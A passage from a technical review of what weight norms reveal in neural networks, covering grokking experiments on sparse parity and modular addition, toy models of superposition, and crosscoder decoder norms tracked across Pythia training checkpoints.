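Merrill and colleagues write that the subnetwork's control over predictions is "likely a causal effect of norm growth". But the neurons may also have been turning towards the relevant bits at the time, which could have caused both their growth and the jump in accuracy.

Saved checkpoints could be used to test whether growth alone explains the jump in accuracy, by measuring the group's own accuracy on new inputs before it grows. If every neuron in the group grows by the same factor, the group's combined output gets larger but keeps its sign, so the group's own predictions stay the same and only its influence relative to the other neurons changes. If the group's accuracy is already high before it grows, it has learned the task and only needs to outweigh the rest of the network. If its accuracy is near chance, its neurons still have to change direction,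 and growth cannot be the whole explanation. The published agreement curves do not settle this, because they compare the group with the full network, which is itself near chance before the jump.

A direct test would repeat a run with the same seed and data, so that the same neurons would normally win. Just before the transition, one would fix the product of each winning neuron's two norms but let its direction keep changing. A control run would do the same to randomly chosen neurons. If the jump was delayed only when the winning neurons were held fixed in this way, their growth would be a cause of it. One would also have to check whether other neurons had taken their place, since the network has nearly 1,000 spare ones. The reverse test would increase the winning neurons' norms early, without changing their directions, to see whether the jump came sooner.

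### Changing which neurons stay in use

More recent experiments also found that neurons become inactive during grokking. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the share of inactive neurons drops quickly during memorization and then rises, and that the rise starts sooner with stronger weight decay. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses data from a physical model of magnetism, a substantial fraction of neurons became inactive during grokking, between epochs 10,000 and 17,000. Neither result shows that the network needed to lose those neurons to generalize.

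*Grokking Can Be Steered* tested this by changing the gradients of individual neurons. The networks learned addition modulo 31 and had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. To measure how widely the first layer shared the work, the experiment used an effective number of neurons:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j \|a_j\|\right)^2}{\sum_j \|a_j\|^2}$$

This measure equals 256 if all the outgoing norms are equal, and 1 if only one is nonzero. With ordinary training, it was about 255 when the network first fitted the training data. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, it had fallen to between 151 and 172, and it changed little afterwards. About 84 of the 256 neurons ended with an outgoing norm below a tenth of the layer's average.

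Other runs rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights so that every neuron's gradient had the same length but kept its direction. These networks also grokked and used the same method of addition, but they ended with about 254 effective neurons. Their average test accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 99.8% for ordinary training. A network can therefore generalize on this task without concentrating the computation in a few neurons.

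Further runs confirmed that neurons stay in use when their gradients are large enough relative to weight decay. Adjusting only each neuron's decay spread the computation across neurons just as widely. Equalizing the gradients while keeping each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay left about 147 effective neurons. Holding the incoming norms fixed had little effect, leaving about 169. The ratio matters here because these networks were trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, and the decay was part of the gradient that Adam rescaled.

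The experiment also equalized the gradients in a network that had already grokked. Within 300 epochs, the effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to more than 243, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. Removing individual neurons showed that more of them now affected the output. Their norms had grown because they had begun contributing to a computation that the network could already perform, so a rising norm need not mean that the network has learned anything new.

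These results do not rule out selective growth as the cause of grokking in the sparse-parity network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found a similar spreading effect on sparse parity, but its networks generalized on that task without a delay. They were also trained with a different optimizer from the one Merrill and colleagues used.

### Explanations based on the total norm

Other explanations of grokking use only the total norm of the network's weights. *Omnigrok* (2022) describes training loss as high below a critical norm and low above it, and test loss as low only in a moderate range. A network that starts with large weights can quickly find one of many solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Weight decay then slowly lowers the norm to the range where the network generalizes. In support of this account, *Omnigrok* reports that larger starting weights can induce grokking.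 *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) found that the total norm usually begins to fall before test accuracy rises.

In their circuit-efficiency account, Varma and colleagues (2023) compare two circuits, or groups of weights, within the same network, one that memorises the training data and one that generalises. The generalising circuit produces larger outputs for the same norm, so weight decay favours it once both can fit the data. The circuits compete much as individual neurons do, but each circuit is a larger group of weights. In this account, the useful weights can grow while the total norm falls.

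With PyTorch's default initialization, the sparse-parity network would start with a total norm of about 18.5 and outgoing weights no larger than 0.032. In the eight-neuron solution, the total norm is only 4 because the other 992 neurons have disappeared, but the outgoing weights of the remaining eight have grown at least thirtyfold, to 1.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues that after memorisation, weight decay moves the network in the direction that reduces its total norm fastest while still fitting the training data. Its simplest case is a linear model with three weights and one training example, whose inputs are all 1 and whose target is 3. Any weights that add up to 3 fit the example, but the model slowly approaches $(1,1,1)$, which has the smallest norm and computes the sum of any three numbers. If it started at $(3,0,0)$, the total norm would fall from 3 to 1.73 as one weight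 shrank and the other two grew.

Manir and Rupa claim that grokking occurs at a characteristic weight norm. They measured the root mean square (RMS) of all the parameters in six networks, with one seed for each. In the five networks of width 512, the RMS at grokking averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. A network of width 256 grokked at 0.0695, which they attribute to its having fewer parameters. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, later cited this result as showing that the RMS norm governs when grokking occurs.

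The evidence for this is fairly weak. The five values range from 0.0160 to 0.0254, a factor of 1.6. In every run, the RMS norm fell quickly and then levelled off, and grokking happened when it was near its lowest value. Any event late in training would therefore have occurred at a similar norm, whether or not the norm caused it. Manir and Rupa also read the norm at the step where each network grokked and did not use it to predict that step.

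They emphasise that networks with ReLU and GELU, a smoother nonlinearity, grokked at almost the same norm, although the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. But the GELU network in this comparison had twice as much weight decay. With equal decay, the delay was 180,000 steps for ReLU and 54,000 for GELU, a ratio of 3.3. The norms were still close, at 0.0219 and 0.0236.

### Holding the total norm fixed

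To test whether the total norm itself matters, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled it in networks learning addition modulo 59. In ordinary training, the networks grokked at a total norm of about 55, which varied by only 1 to 2% when the amount of training data changed. They then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data, but after the network had memorised the data, they rescaled all its weights at every step to hold the total norm at a chosen value.

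The networks grokked at every norm tested, but larger norms made them take much longer:

| Total norm held at | Relative to ordinary grokking norm | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

In the last row, a few runs had not grokked when training ended at 30,000 steps, so the true median may be slightly higher. No run at this norm grokked before step 20,000, so if training had ended by then, large norms would have seemed to prevent grokking. The network does not have to reach a critical norm to grok, but in this setting the total norm strongly affects how long grokking takes.

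This result does not contradict selective growth. Truong and colleagues multiplied all the weights by the same factor, so individual neurons could still grow or shrink relative to the others. Their experiment shows the effect of the network's overall scale, but not whether a few neurons have to outgrow the rest.

The effect also depends on the task and architecture. It reappeared in a small attention model without normalization layers but was much weaker in one with them, because these layers rescale the activations. On sparse parity, the norm at which grokking occurred changed with the amount of training data. Holding the norm high on this task had the same effect as weaker weight decay, so the experiment could not separate the two. The causal evidence for the total norm is therefore weakest on sparse parity, the task for which Merrill and colleagues plotted individual neurons.

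### Networks with matched norms

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, asked whether a small norm or the right set of connections makes a network generalize quickly. They trained a network with 48 hidden neurons on addition modulo 67 until it grokked, then pruned the weights with the smallest magnitudes, usually 60% of the total. They reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the pruned network. Its test accuracy rose at almost the same time as its training accuracy.

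Removing weights lowers the norm, so Minegishi and colleagues compared the pruned network with full networks whose starting weights were scaled down to the same norm. One control matched the L2 norm and another matched the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. Both took much longer to generalize than the pruned network. Networks with equally few connections, chosen at random or by standard methods that prune before training, did not generalize faster than the original network. They conclude that the choice of connections matters more than the norm or the number of connections.

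The norm-matched controls match the norm only at the start, so they are less decisive than they seem. Truong and colleagues found that rescaling the weights once and then continuing training changed the time to grokking by only about 15%, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. Keeping the norm low throughout training might have had a larger effect. The connections also came from a network that had already solved the task, so they carried information about the solution that the controls lacked.

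Minegishi and colleagues selected weights by their final size but then reset them to their original values, so the benefit could not have come from the large final values themselves. The positions of those weights contained useful information about the task. This supports using final weight size to find relevant parts of a network, although the experiment selected individual weights and not whole neurons.

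They also took a network that had memorised the training data and searched for connections to remove, leaving the other weights unchanged. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs. The network therefore already contained most of a generalising solution, which could appear without the surviving weights growing. But deleting a weight sets it to zero, so this procedure also lowered the total norm and removed competing contributions to the output.

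### Grokking without a falling norm

Some networks grok without weight decay. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues observed this with ordinary gradient descent, in experiments summarised in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026). They explain the delay before generalization as a shift from lazy training, which is enough to fit the training data, to learning the task-specific features needed to generalize. The delay requires an intermediate amount of data, enough for the network to learn these features eventually but little enough for it to fit the training examples without them.

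*When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that generalized on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their total norm rose continuously. Truong and colleagues cite similar findings by Golechha (2024) on film reviews and images of handwritten digits. Grokking therefore does not require a falling total norm, even if a fall often precedes it and can affect the delay.

A rising total norm is just as hard to interpret. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes how training without weight decay can keep lowering the loss by making the outputs larger, even if the predictions stay the same. If this makes every neuron grow by the same factor, none gains influence relative to the others. Dividing each neuron's norm by the layer's average would remove this shared growth and show whether some neurons had grown more than the rest.

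## Norm as a sign of which features a small network represents

Merrill and colleagues knew which bits mattered in sparse parity, but they still had to infer what each growing neuron represented. A stricter test of weight norms needs a network with a known list of features and one weight vector for each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built such a network in *Toy Models of Superposition* to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' vectors overlap.

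### The toy model

The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When $S$ is high the features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active. Many real features seem to be like this. For example, most words in a text do not refer to any particular famous person. The network compresses the list into $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

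$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{relu}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance $I_i$.

The vector of interest is $W_i$, the $i$-th column of $W$, which is what feature $i$ adds to the hidden layer when its value is 1. A hidden neuron's incoming weights form a row of $W$, with one entry for every feature. Because the hidden layer has no ReLU, rotating it leaves every output unchanged, but it can change the neurons' incoming norms. Suppose two features have the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The two hidden neurons then have incoming norms of 1.41 and 0, but after a rotation of 45 degrees both have a norm of 1. The features' own norms are 1 before and after.

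This model is an unusually clean test of norm as an indicator, partly because Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, so each vector's meaning is known. The model also uses the same matrix to write a feature into the hidden layer and to read it back, so doubling $W_i$ quadruples the feature's contribution to its own output. No separate outgoing weights can cancel this change, so the length of $W_i$ can be interpreted on its own.

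### Why norms settle near 1 or 0

If feature $i$ is the only active one, its output is $\mathrm{relu}(\|W_i\|^2x_i+b_i)$. With no bias, the reconstruction is perfect when the norm is 1 and always zero when the norm is 0. For a version of the network without ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks to write the loss as roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

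They call the two sums feature benefit and interference. For a feature with no neighbours, only the feature benefit matters, and gradient flow changes its norm $s$ at the rate $4I_i\,s(1-s^2)$. The norm therefore follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as a single neuron fitting a target and levels off at 1.

Interference can stop this growth. Suppose there is only one hidden dimension, feature 1 already has a weight of 1, and feature 2 has a small weight $v$. The loss then changes by about $(I_1-I_2)v^2$. If feature 2 is less important, this weight raises the loss, so training shrinks it back to zero.

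Adding the ReLU removes this obstacle when $v$ is negative. If only feature 1 is active, the output for feature 2 would be negative, so the ReLU sets it to the correct value of zero. The weight $v$ can therefore reach $-1$. The network then reconstructs both features perfectly except when both are active. Elhage and colleagues call two opposite vectors like these an antipodal pair.

The benefit depends on how often the features coincide. If they are equally important and each is active with probability $p$, ignoring one of them gives a squared error of $p/3-p^2/4$, even if the network always outputs that feature's average value. The antipodal pair gives $p^2/3$, which is lower when $p$ is below $4/7$. At $p=0.1$, the pair cuts the error from 0.031 to 0.003. The better of these two solutions gives feature 2 a norm of 1 when $p$ is below $4/7$ and 0 when it is above. Elhage and colleagues found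 the same kind of abrupt switch in trained networks as they varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the extra one.

With five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when the data were dense. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

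A feature's norm can also drop to zero because the feature becomes rarer. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and then changed how often one of them occurred while keeping its importance and the network's number of dimensions the same. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs and left the rare feature out.

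### Three ways to summarise the norms

Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality as the fraction of a hidden dimension that it has to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. Each feature has a dimensionality of $1/(1+1)=1/2$ in an antipodal pair and $2/5$ in a regular pentagon. When the network packs its features efficiently, the dimensionalities add up to about $m$.

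A simpler summary, which Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, is the fraction of features with a norm above 1/2. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, avoid a cutoff by using the participation ratio:

$$r=\frac{\left(\sum_i\|W_i\|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\|W_i\|^4}$$

If $k$ vectors have equal norms and the rest are zero, $r=k$. For norms of 1, 1 and 0.1, $r=2.01^2/2.0001\approx2.02$. The formula has the same form as the effective number of neurons in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, but it uses squared norms, so short vectors count for less.

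The three summaries can disagree, and all three can miss what the network is doing:

| Feature vectors | Dimensionality of each | Share with norm above 1/2 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 100% | 2 |
| $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,0.1)$ | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 67% | 2.02 |
| $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0.1,0)$ | 0.498, 0.498, 0.005 | 67% | 2.02 |
| $(0.71,0)$, $(0.71,0)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 100% | 2 |
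| 100 perpendicular vectors of length 0.01 | 1 each | 0% | 100 |

A vector of length 0.1 has a dimensionality of 1 if no other vector points along its axis, and almost 0 if it shares the axis with longer vectors. Dimensionality therefore depends on how much a feature shares its direction and depends little on its length. The participation ratio ignores overall scale, so a network that has learned nothing can score as highly as one that represents every feature, if its norms are tiny but equal. Counting the norms above 1/2 avoids this mistake only because the reconstruction task makes 1 the natural length for a represented feature.

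A more serious problem is that all three summaries give the same results for two features the network has merged as for an antipodal pair, which it can usually tell apart. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features tend to occur together and the network has room for only one, it can store their combination, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. The two features then have identical vectors of length 0.71, so the network cannot recover their values separately. To distinguish the two cases, one has to check the sign of the dot product between the vectors or measure the reconstruction error.

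### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues also plotted the dimensionality of each feature during training, using a network in which every feature eventually became part of an antipodal pair. The curves were flat for long periods, then jumped to new values, and some features swapped places. The loss fell suddenly at each jump, slightly at the first and more at the second. They suspect that smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps like these, which fits the later theory by Ren and colleagues.

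A feature's dimensionality can jump without a jump in its norm. Suppose a feature has a dimension to itself and another feature then grows in the opposite direction. The original feature's dimensionality falls from 1 to 1/2, but its norm stays at 1. Plotting norms alongside dimensionalities would show which feature had grown.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, explained the flat periods for a small network with two hidden dimensions and six features, exactly one of which was active at a time. They proved that the gradient of the loss is zero when the represented features form certain regular polygons and the other features are switched off. The loss can therefore plateau near such an arrangement.

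They then trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting near a square so that the runs would pass through several plateaus. The plateaus matched the arrangements they had classified, and some networks moved from a square to a pentagon as they began to represent a fifth feature. None moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon represents all six features and has a lower loss (0.048 compared with 0.069). A near-zero norm can therefore mean that training got stuck before the network represented a feature it had room for.

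Even for represented features, the norm varied from 1 in the square to 1.17 in the pentagon and 1.32 in the hexagon. In a square, the vectors are perpendicular or opposite, so one active feature never produces a positive output for another. In a hexagon, neighbouring vectors are only 60 degrees apart, so each active feature also raises its neighbours' outputs. A bias of $-0.62$ removes most of this unwanted output but also lowers the feature's own output, and a longer vector partly makes up for that.

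The longest vectors therefore belong to the features that the network reconstructs less accurately. The network reconstructs each represented feature perfectly in the square, but in the hexagon it reconstructs any value below about 0.35 as zero. The hexagon still has a lower total loss because the square leaves out two features, which adds 0.111 to its loss by Chen and colleagues' formula.

Ignored features can also have nonzero norms. In the pentagon, the sixth feature's vector can have any length up to about 0.24, in any direction, without changing any output, provided its bias is negative enough. Other plateaus include features that should be corners of a square but have very negative biases. With a norm of 1.2 and a bias of $-1.5$, such a feature's output would always be zero, but a count of norms above 1/2 would wrongly include it. Logging the biases as well as the norms would reveal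 the error.

### The same data with different weight decay

If a norm measured only the feature, changing the optimizer would not change which features have large norms. Liu and colleagues tested how much the optimizer affects this, using 1,000 features and 10 to 100 hidden dimensions. On average, one feature was active per input, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature was proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$, the most common feature occurred 1,000 times as often as the rarest.

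They varied a weight-decay setting, $\gamma$, from $-1$ to 1. Positive values gave ordinary weight decay. Negative values did something different from simply reversing it: they pulled each feature's norm towards 1 from either side. Before the gradient of the loss is added, the update for negative $\gamma$ is

$$W_i\leftarrow W_i+\eta|\gamma|\,W_i\left(\frac{1}{\|W_i\|}-1\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A vector of length 0.5 grows, and one of length 2 shrinks.

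With strong enough positive decay, the norms clustered near 0 and 1, and the more frequent features had norms near 1. The number of features with norms above 1/2 roughly equaled the number of hidden dimensions, so a network with 100 dimensions represented about 10% of the 1,000 features. With negative decay, nearly all the features had norms above 1/2. This held for a wide range of frequency distributions. Each comparison used the same data, so changing the decay alone could move a feature's norm from near 0 to near 1.

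The pull towards 1 would lengthen the vectors even if the extra length were useless, so the count alone does not show that the network had learned more features. The loss is better evidence. Among networks with the same number of dimensions, those that represented more features by this count also had lower loss, so at least some of the extra vectors were useful.

Under positive decay, the norms also predicted the loss well. If the network perfectly reconstructs features with norms above 1/2 and ignores the others, the expected loss is $4/3$ times the total frequency of the ignored features. With $\alpha=1$, representing the 100 most frequent features out of 1,000 would leave a loss of about 0.41. Measured losses closely matched this kind of prediction, though they were often slightly higher because the networks did not always represent exactly the most frequent features. Very strong decay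 increased the loss by removing features that the network had room to represent.

The same prediction failed when $\gamma$ was negative. The predicted loss was nearly zero because the network ignored almost no features, but the real loss was higher because the features interfered with one another. The norms formed two groups, one slightly above 1 and one slightly below. The group above 1 contained the most frequent features, about $m^2/2$ of them, or 50 for a network with 10 dimensions, and their vectors were close to perpendicular. The vectors of the rarer features, in the group below 1, overlapped much more, and in some networks many were almost parallel. It would be much harder to tell from the hidden layer which of the rarer features was active, although their norms suggest that the network represents them nearly as well as the frequent ones.

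Liu and colleagues also measured norms in four families of language models, using the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for each token. Every token's vector had a norm clearly above zero, which they take as evidence that the models represent all their tokens in superposition. This evidence is weaker than in the toy model because language models predict probabilities instead of reconstructing their input, so a norm of 1 has no special meaning and no obvious cutoff separates represented tokens from unrepresented ones. According to their analysis, the typical norm depends on how uncertain the next token is, and they found that it changes little with the model's width.

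### Equally frequent features and the width of the network

Norms can split into large and small groups even when all features are equally important and equally frequent. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 such features, with an average of 50 active in each input. In narrow networks, the norms separated into one group near zero and another of order 1. With increasing width, the group near zero shrank until it disappeared, leaving every feature with a similar norm. The biases split and merged in the same way.

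All the features in this experiment are statistically identical, so nothing about a feature can explain why its norm is near zero. Which features have near-zero norms must depend on the random starting weights and the examples drawn during training. With a different random seed, the network would presumably leave out different features.

The split itself has a simple explanation. An ignored feature adds a fixed amount to the loss. A represented feature suffers interference from the other represented features, which increases with their number $r$ and decreases with the width $m$. The total cost of representing $r$ features therefore grows roughly as $r^2/m$, while the saving grows only as $r$. The best $r$ is proportional to $m$ until it reaches $n$, the total number of features. Guo and colleagues estimate that this happens at a critical width of about

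$$m^*\sim\bar E\,\log\frac{n}{\bar E}$$

where $\bar E$ is the average number of active features. With the input values they used, their formula gives a width of about 265 for 50 active features out of 10,000, and about 69 for 10 active features. It is an approximation for very large networks, but experiments confirmed that the critical width grows in this way. Even below this width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio.

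Guo and colleagues then made some features more frequent than others, with $\bar E=10$. In narrow networks, the more frequent features were more likely to be represented, as Liu and colleagues had found. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, well above the critical width, the trend reversed, and more frequent features had slightly smaller norms. They explain this in the same way as the pentagon and hexagon. A frequent feature overlaps less with the others, so it needs less negative bias to remove interference and less extra length to compensate for that bias.

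This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' result that the most frequent features had norms above 1 and the rarer ones fell below. Liu and colleagues used an optimizer that pulled norms towards 1, and they studied frequencies that could vary a thousandfold, whereas the most frequent feature in Guo and colleagues' example was only about six times as common as the rarest, and their theory assumes small differences. Neither study isolates what reverses the trend. Until someone does, it is unsafe to infer from a slightly larger norm that one represented feature is more frequent or more important than another.

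### What the norm reflects

In this model, the gap between the two groups gives the clearest information. The network almost certainly represents a feature in some form if the feature's norm is near 1 and its bias is not very negative, and it ignores the feature if the norm is near 0. Whether the network represents a feature at all is the narrowest of the three meanings of feature strength, and the norm measures it well because the task fixes the scale.

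Whether a feature's norm ends up near 0 or near 1 depends on much more than the feature itself. A wider network, weaker weight decay or more frequent occurrences can move it from 0 to 1, and chance determines the outcome among identical features. During training, a falling norm might mean that other features have taken the available dimensions, even if this one would still be useful. The remaining variation around 1 mainly reflects crowding, the bias and anything that acts on the norms directly. A rise from 1 to 1.32 could accompany a less accurate reconstruction.

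A network can also learn features while these norms stay fixed. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,024 features a fixed random vector of length 1. They trained only the output biases and a square matrix, $B$, that transformed the hidden layer before the network read the features back. The loss still fell steadily, and the network learned frequent and rare features in parallel. The relevant quantity in such a network is $W_i^{\top}BW_i$, the amount by which feature $i$ raises its own output before the bias and ReLU. The norm is a useful sign of which features the original model represents because this quantity equals $\|W_i\|^2$ in that model.

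Polysemantic hidden neurons are another complication. Elhage and colleagues trained a version with ten features and a ReLU on each of its five hidden neurons. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were active at least half the time, but each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons when the features were active 4% of the time or less. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature had its own pair, each neuron would contribute to four features.

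Suppose every represented feature's vector has length 1, divided equally between its two neurons. A neuron that serves four features then has an incoming norm of $\sqrt{4\times\tfrac12}\approx1.41$, compared with 1 for a neuron dedicated to a single feature. If the network stopped representing one of the four, the neuron's norm would fall only to 1.22, which is still larger than the dedicated neuron's. The norm curve would not show which feature had been lost.

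## Following one feature through pretraining by its decoder norm

Polysemantic neurons make norm curves harder to interpret in language models, as they do in the toy model. Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) argue in *CHRONOLENS* that a single dimension of a model's activations is a poor unit of study because information about language is spread over many dimensions and one dimension may take part in several unrelated computations. A neuron's norm curve can therefore mix parts of many features' histories, with the rest of each history spread across other neurons' curves.

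A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary, a large set of directions chosen so that each activation vector is roughly the sum of a few of them, and each direction is a candidate feature. A feature is hard to follow through training with a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, because feature 12 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 12 in the next. Matching features by similarity is error-prone, according to *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), because even dictionaries fitted from different random seeds learn partly different features.

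*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a single dictionary fitted to several layers or models at once, so that each feature has the same index in all of them. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to compare checkpoints from the same training run.

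### One dictionary for all the checkpoints

To fit the dictionary, one runs the same text through every checkpoint and records the activation vector $a^t(x)$ for each token $x$ and checkpoint $t$, always at the same layer. The crosscoder then computes

$$f_i(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t e_i^t\cdot a^t(x)+b_i\Big),\qquad \hat a^t(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^t+c^t$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the code of feature $i$. All checkpoints share it, and the function $\sigma$ sets it to zero for most tokens. Each checkpoint has its own decoder vector $d_i^t$ for the feature, so the feature's direction and length can change during training. The length of this vector, $\|d_i^t\|$, is the decoder norm. For example, if a feature for plural nouns has a code of 2 on the word "keys" and decoder norms of 0, 0.5 and 1 at three checkpoints, it adds vectors of length 0, 1 and 2 to their reconstructions.

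Training minimises

$$\sum_t\|a^t(x)-\hat a^t(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i\Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\|d_i^t\|\big)$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty on the length of each feature's contribution, which is the code multiplied by the decoder norm. If the penalty covered only the codes, training could reduce it by making the codes tiny and the decoder vectors very long. Bayazit and colleagues used the simplest version, an L1 penalty with $\Omega(z)=z$. Ge and colleagues and He and colleagues used penalties based on $\tanh(z)$, which levels off at 1, so a very long contribution is penalized little more than a moderate one.

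### Why the norm falls where a feature is absent

Suppose everything except $d_i^t$ is fixed, and let $r^t(x)$ be the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained. With the L1 penalty, the terms that depend on $d_i^t$, averaged over tokens, are

$$\mathbb E[f_i^2]\,\|d_i^t-u_i^t\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb E[f_i]\,\|d_i^t\|,\qquad u_i^t=\frac{\mathbb E[f_i\,r^t]}{\mathbb E[f_i^2]}$$

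Here $u_i^t$ is the vector that best predicts the unexplained part from the feature's code. If a checkpoint does not represent the feature, nothing in its activations varies with the code, so $u_i^t$ is zero. Both terms are then smallest when the decoder norm is zero. If the checkpoint does represent the feature, the best decoder vector points along $u_i^t$ and has length

$$\|d_i^t\|=\max\left(0,\ \|u_i^t\|-\frac{\lambda\,\mathbb E[f_i]}{2\,\mathbb E[f_i^2]}\right)$$

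This supports Ge and colleagues' claim that the decoder norm reflects a feature's presence and strength at each checkpoint, and shows that minimizing the reconstruction error alone would reduce an absent feature's norm to zero. The penalty subtracts the same amount from the feature's norm at every checkpoint, so it can reduce the norm to zero where the feature is present but weak.

In practice, a feature that is absent at a checkpoint keeps a small positive decoder norm there. Ge and colleagues' crosscoder has a gate that sets a feature's contribution at a checkpoint to zero unless the code times the decoder norm exceeds a learned threshold. A feature whose contribution is zero doesn't affect the reconstruction, so little shrinks its norm further.

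### Two groups of features in Pythia

Ge and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open language models, each with 154 public checkpoints. They chose 32 checkpoints between step 0 and the final step, 143,000, including all 20 before step 10,000. They recorded activations from a middle layer of two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their largest dictionary for the smaller model had 98,304 features, or 128 for each of the activation vector's 768 dimensions. It reconstructed activations from individual checkpoints about as well as sparse autoencoders fitted to each checkpoint separately.

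Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialization features were present before training. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly decayed. These features mostly carried information about individual tokens, which even a random network passes from layer to layer. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000. Their norms rose abruptly in some cases and gradually in others, and peaked at various later times. Ge and colleagues found the same two groups in Pythia models trained from two other random seeds, and also when they used a different text collection or only 16 checkpoints.

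The model's loss fell quickly before the emergent features formed. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model was learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions soon came close to these frequencies, and its loss approached the lowest value they allow. A dictionary of sparse features can miss this kind of learning, so flat decoder norms do not mean that training has stalled.

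Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, a threshold meant to exclude the small norms of absent features. Most emergent features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that formed at that step and never faded would last for the other 21, or 66%. Most emergent features therefore seem to have lasted nearly as long as they could. Because this measure counts checkpoints rather than training steps, a feature that formed at step 10,000 and lasted to the end would have a lifetime of only 12 checkpoints, or 38%, even though it existed for 93% of training.

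Features whose norms peaked later tended to be somewhat more complex. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (a rich theme that appears in varied contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the time each feature's norm peaked. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.002$), but it is weak. Peak time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

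Specific types of feature appeared in a clearer order. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which recognise a repeated sequence and help the model continue it, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because the induction mechanism depends on information about previous tokens.

Around step 1,000, most features' decoder vectors turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, then rotated much more slowly. This was one of the largest changes, but the norm curves do not show it, because a feature can keep the same index and a similar norm while the model represents it in an almost entirely new direction. Plotting the angle between each decoder vector and its final direction would reveal the change.

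### Checking the norm against probes

Ge and colleagues tested whether a feature is easier to decode at checkpoints where its decoder norm is larger. Using a dictionary with 6,144 features for the smaller Pythia model, they trained a linear probe for every feature at every checkpoint. Each probe used that checkpoint's activations to predict whether the feature was active. They trained the probes for 100 million tokens and used the training loss as the measure of error. Then, for each feature, they correlated the probe's error with the decoder norm across checkpoints.

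The correlation between decoder norm and probe error averaged $-0.867$ across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153, so probes usually made smaller errors where norms were larger. The norm accounts for about 75% of the variation in a feature's probe error at the average correlation, and about 51% at a correlation one standard deviation weaker.

It makes sense to calculate the correlation separately for each feature, because the probe's loss depends on how often the feature is active. A probe that has learned only this frequency would have a loss of 0.056 for a feature active on 1% of tokens and 0.693 for one active on half of them, so the rarer feature would look much easier to decode. Each feature has the same labels at every checkpoint, so its frequency cannot affect comparisons between them.

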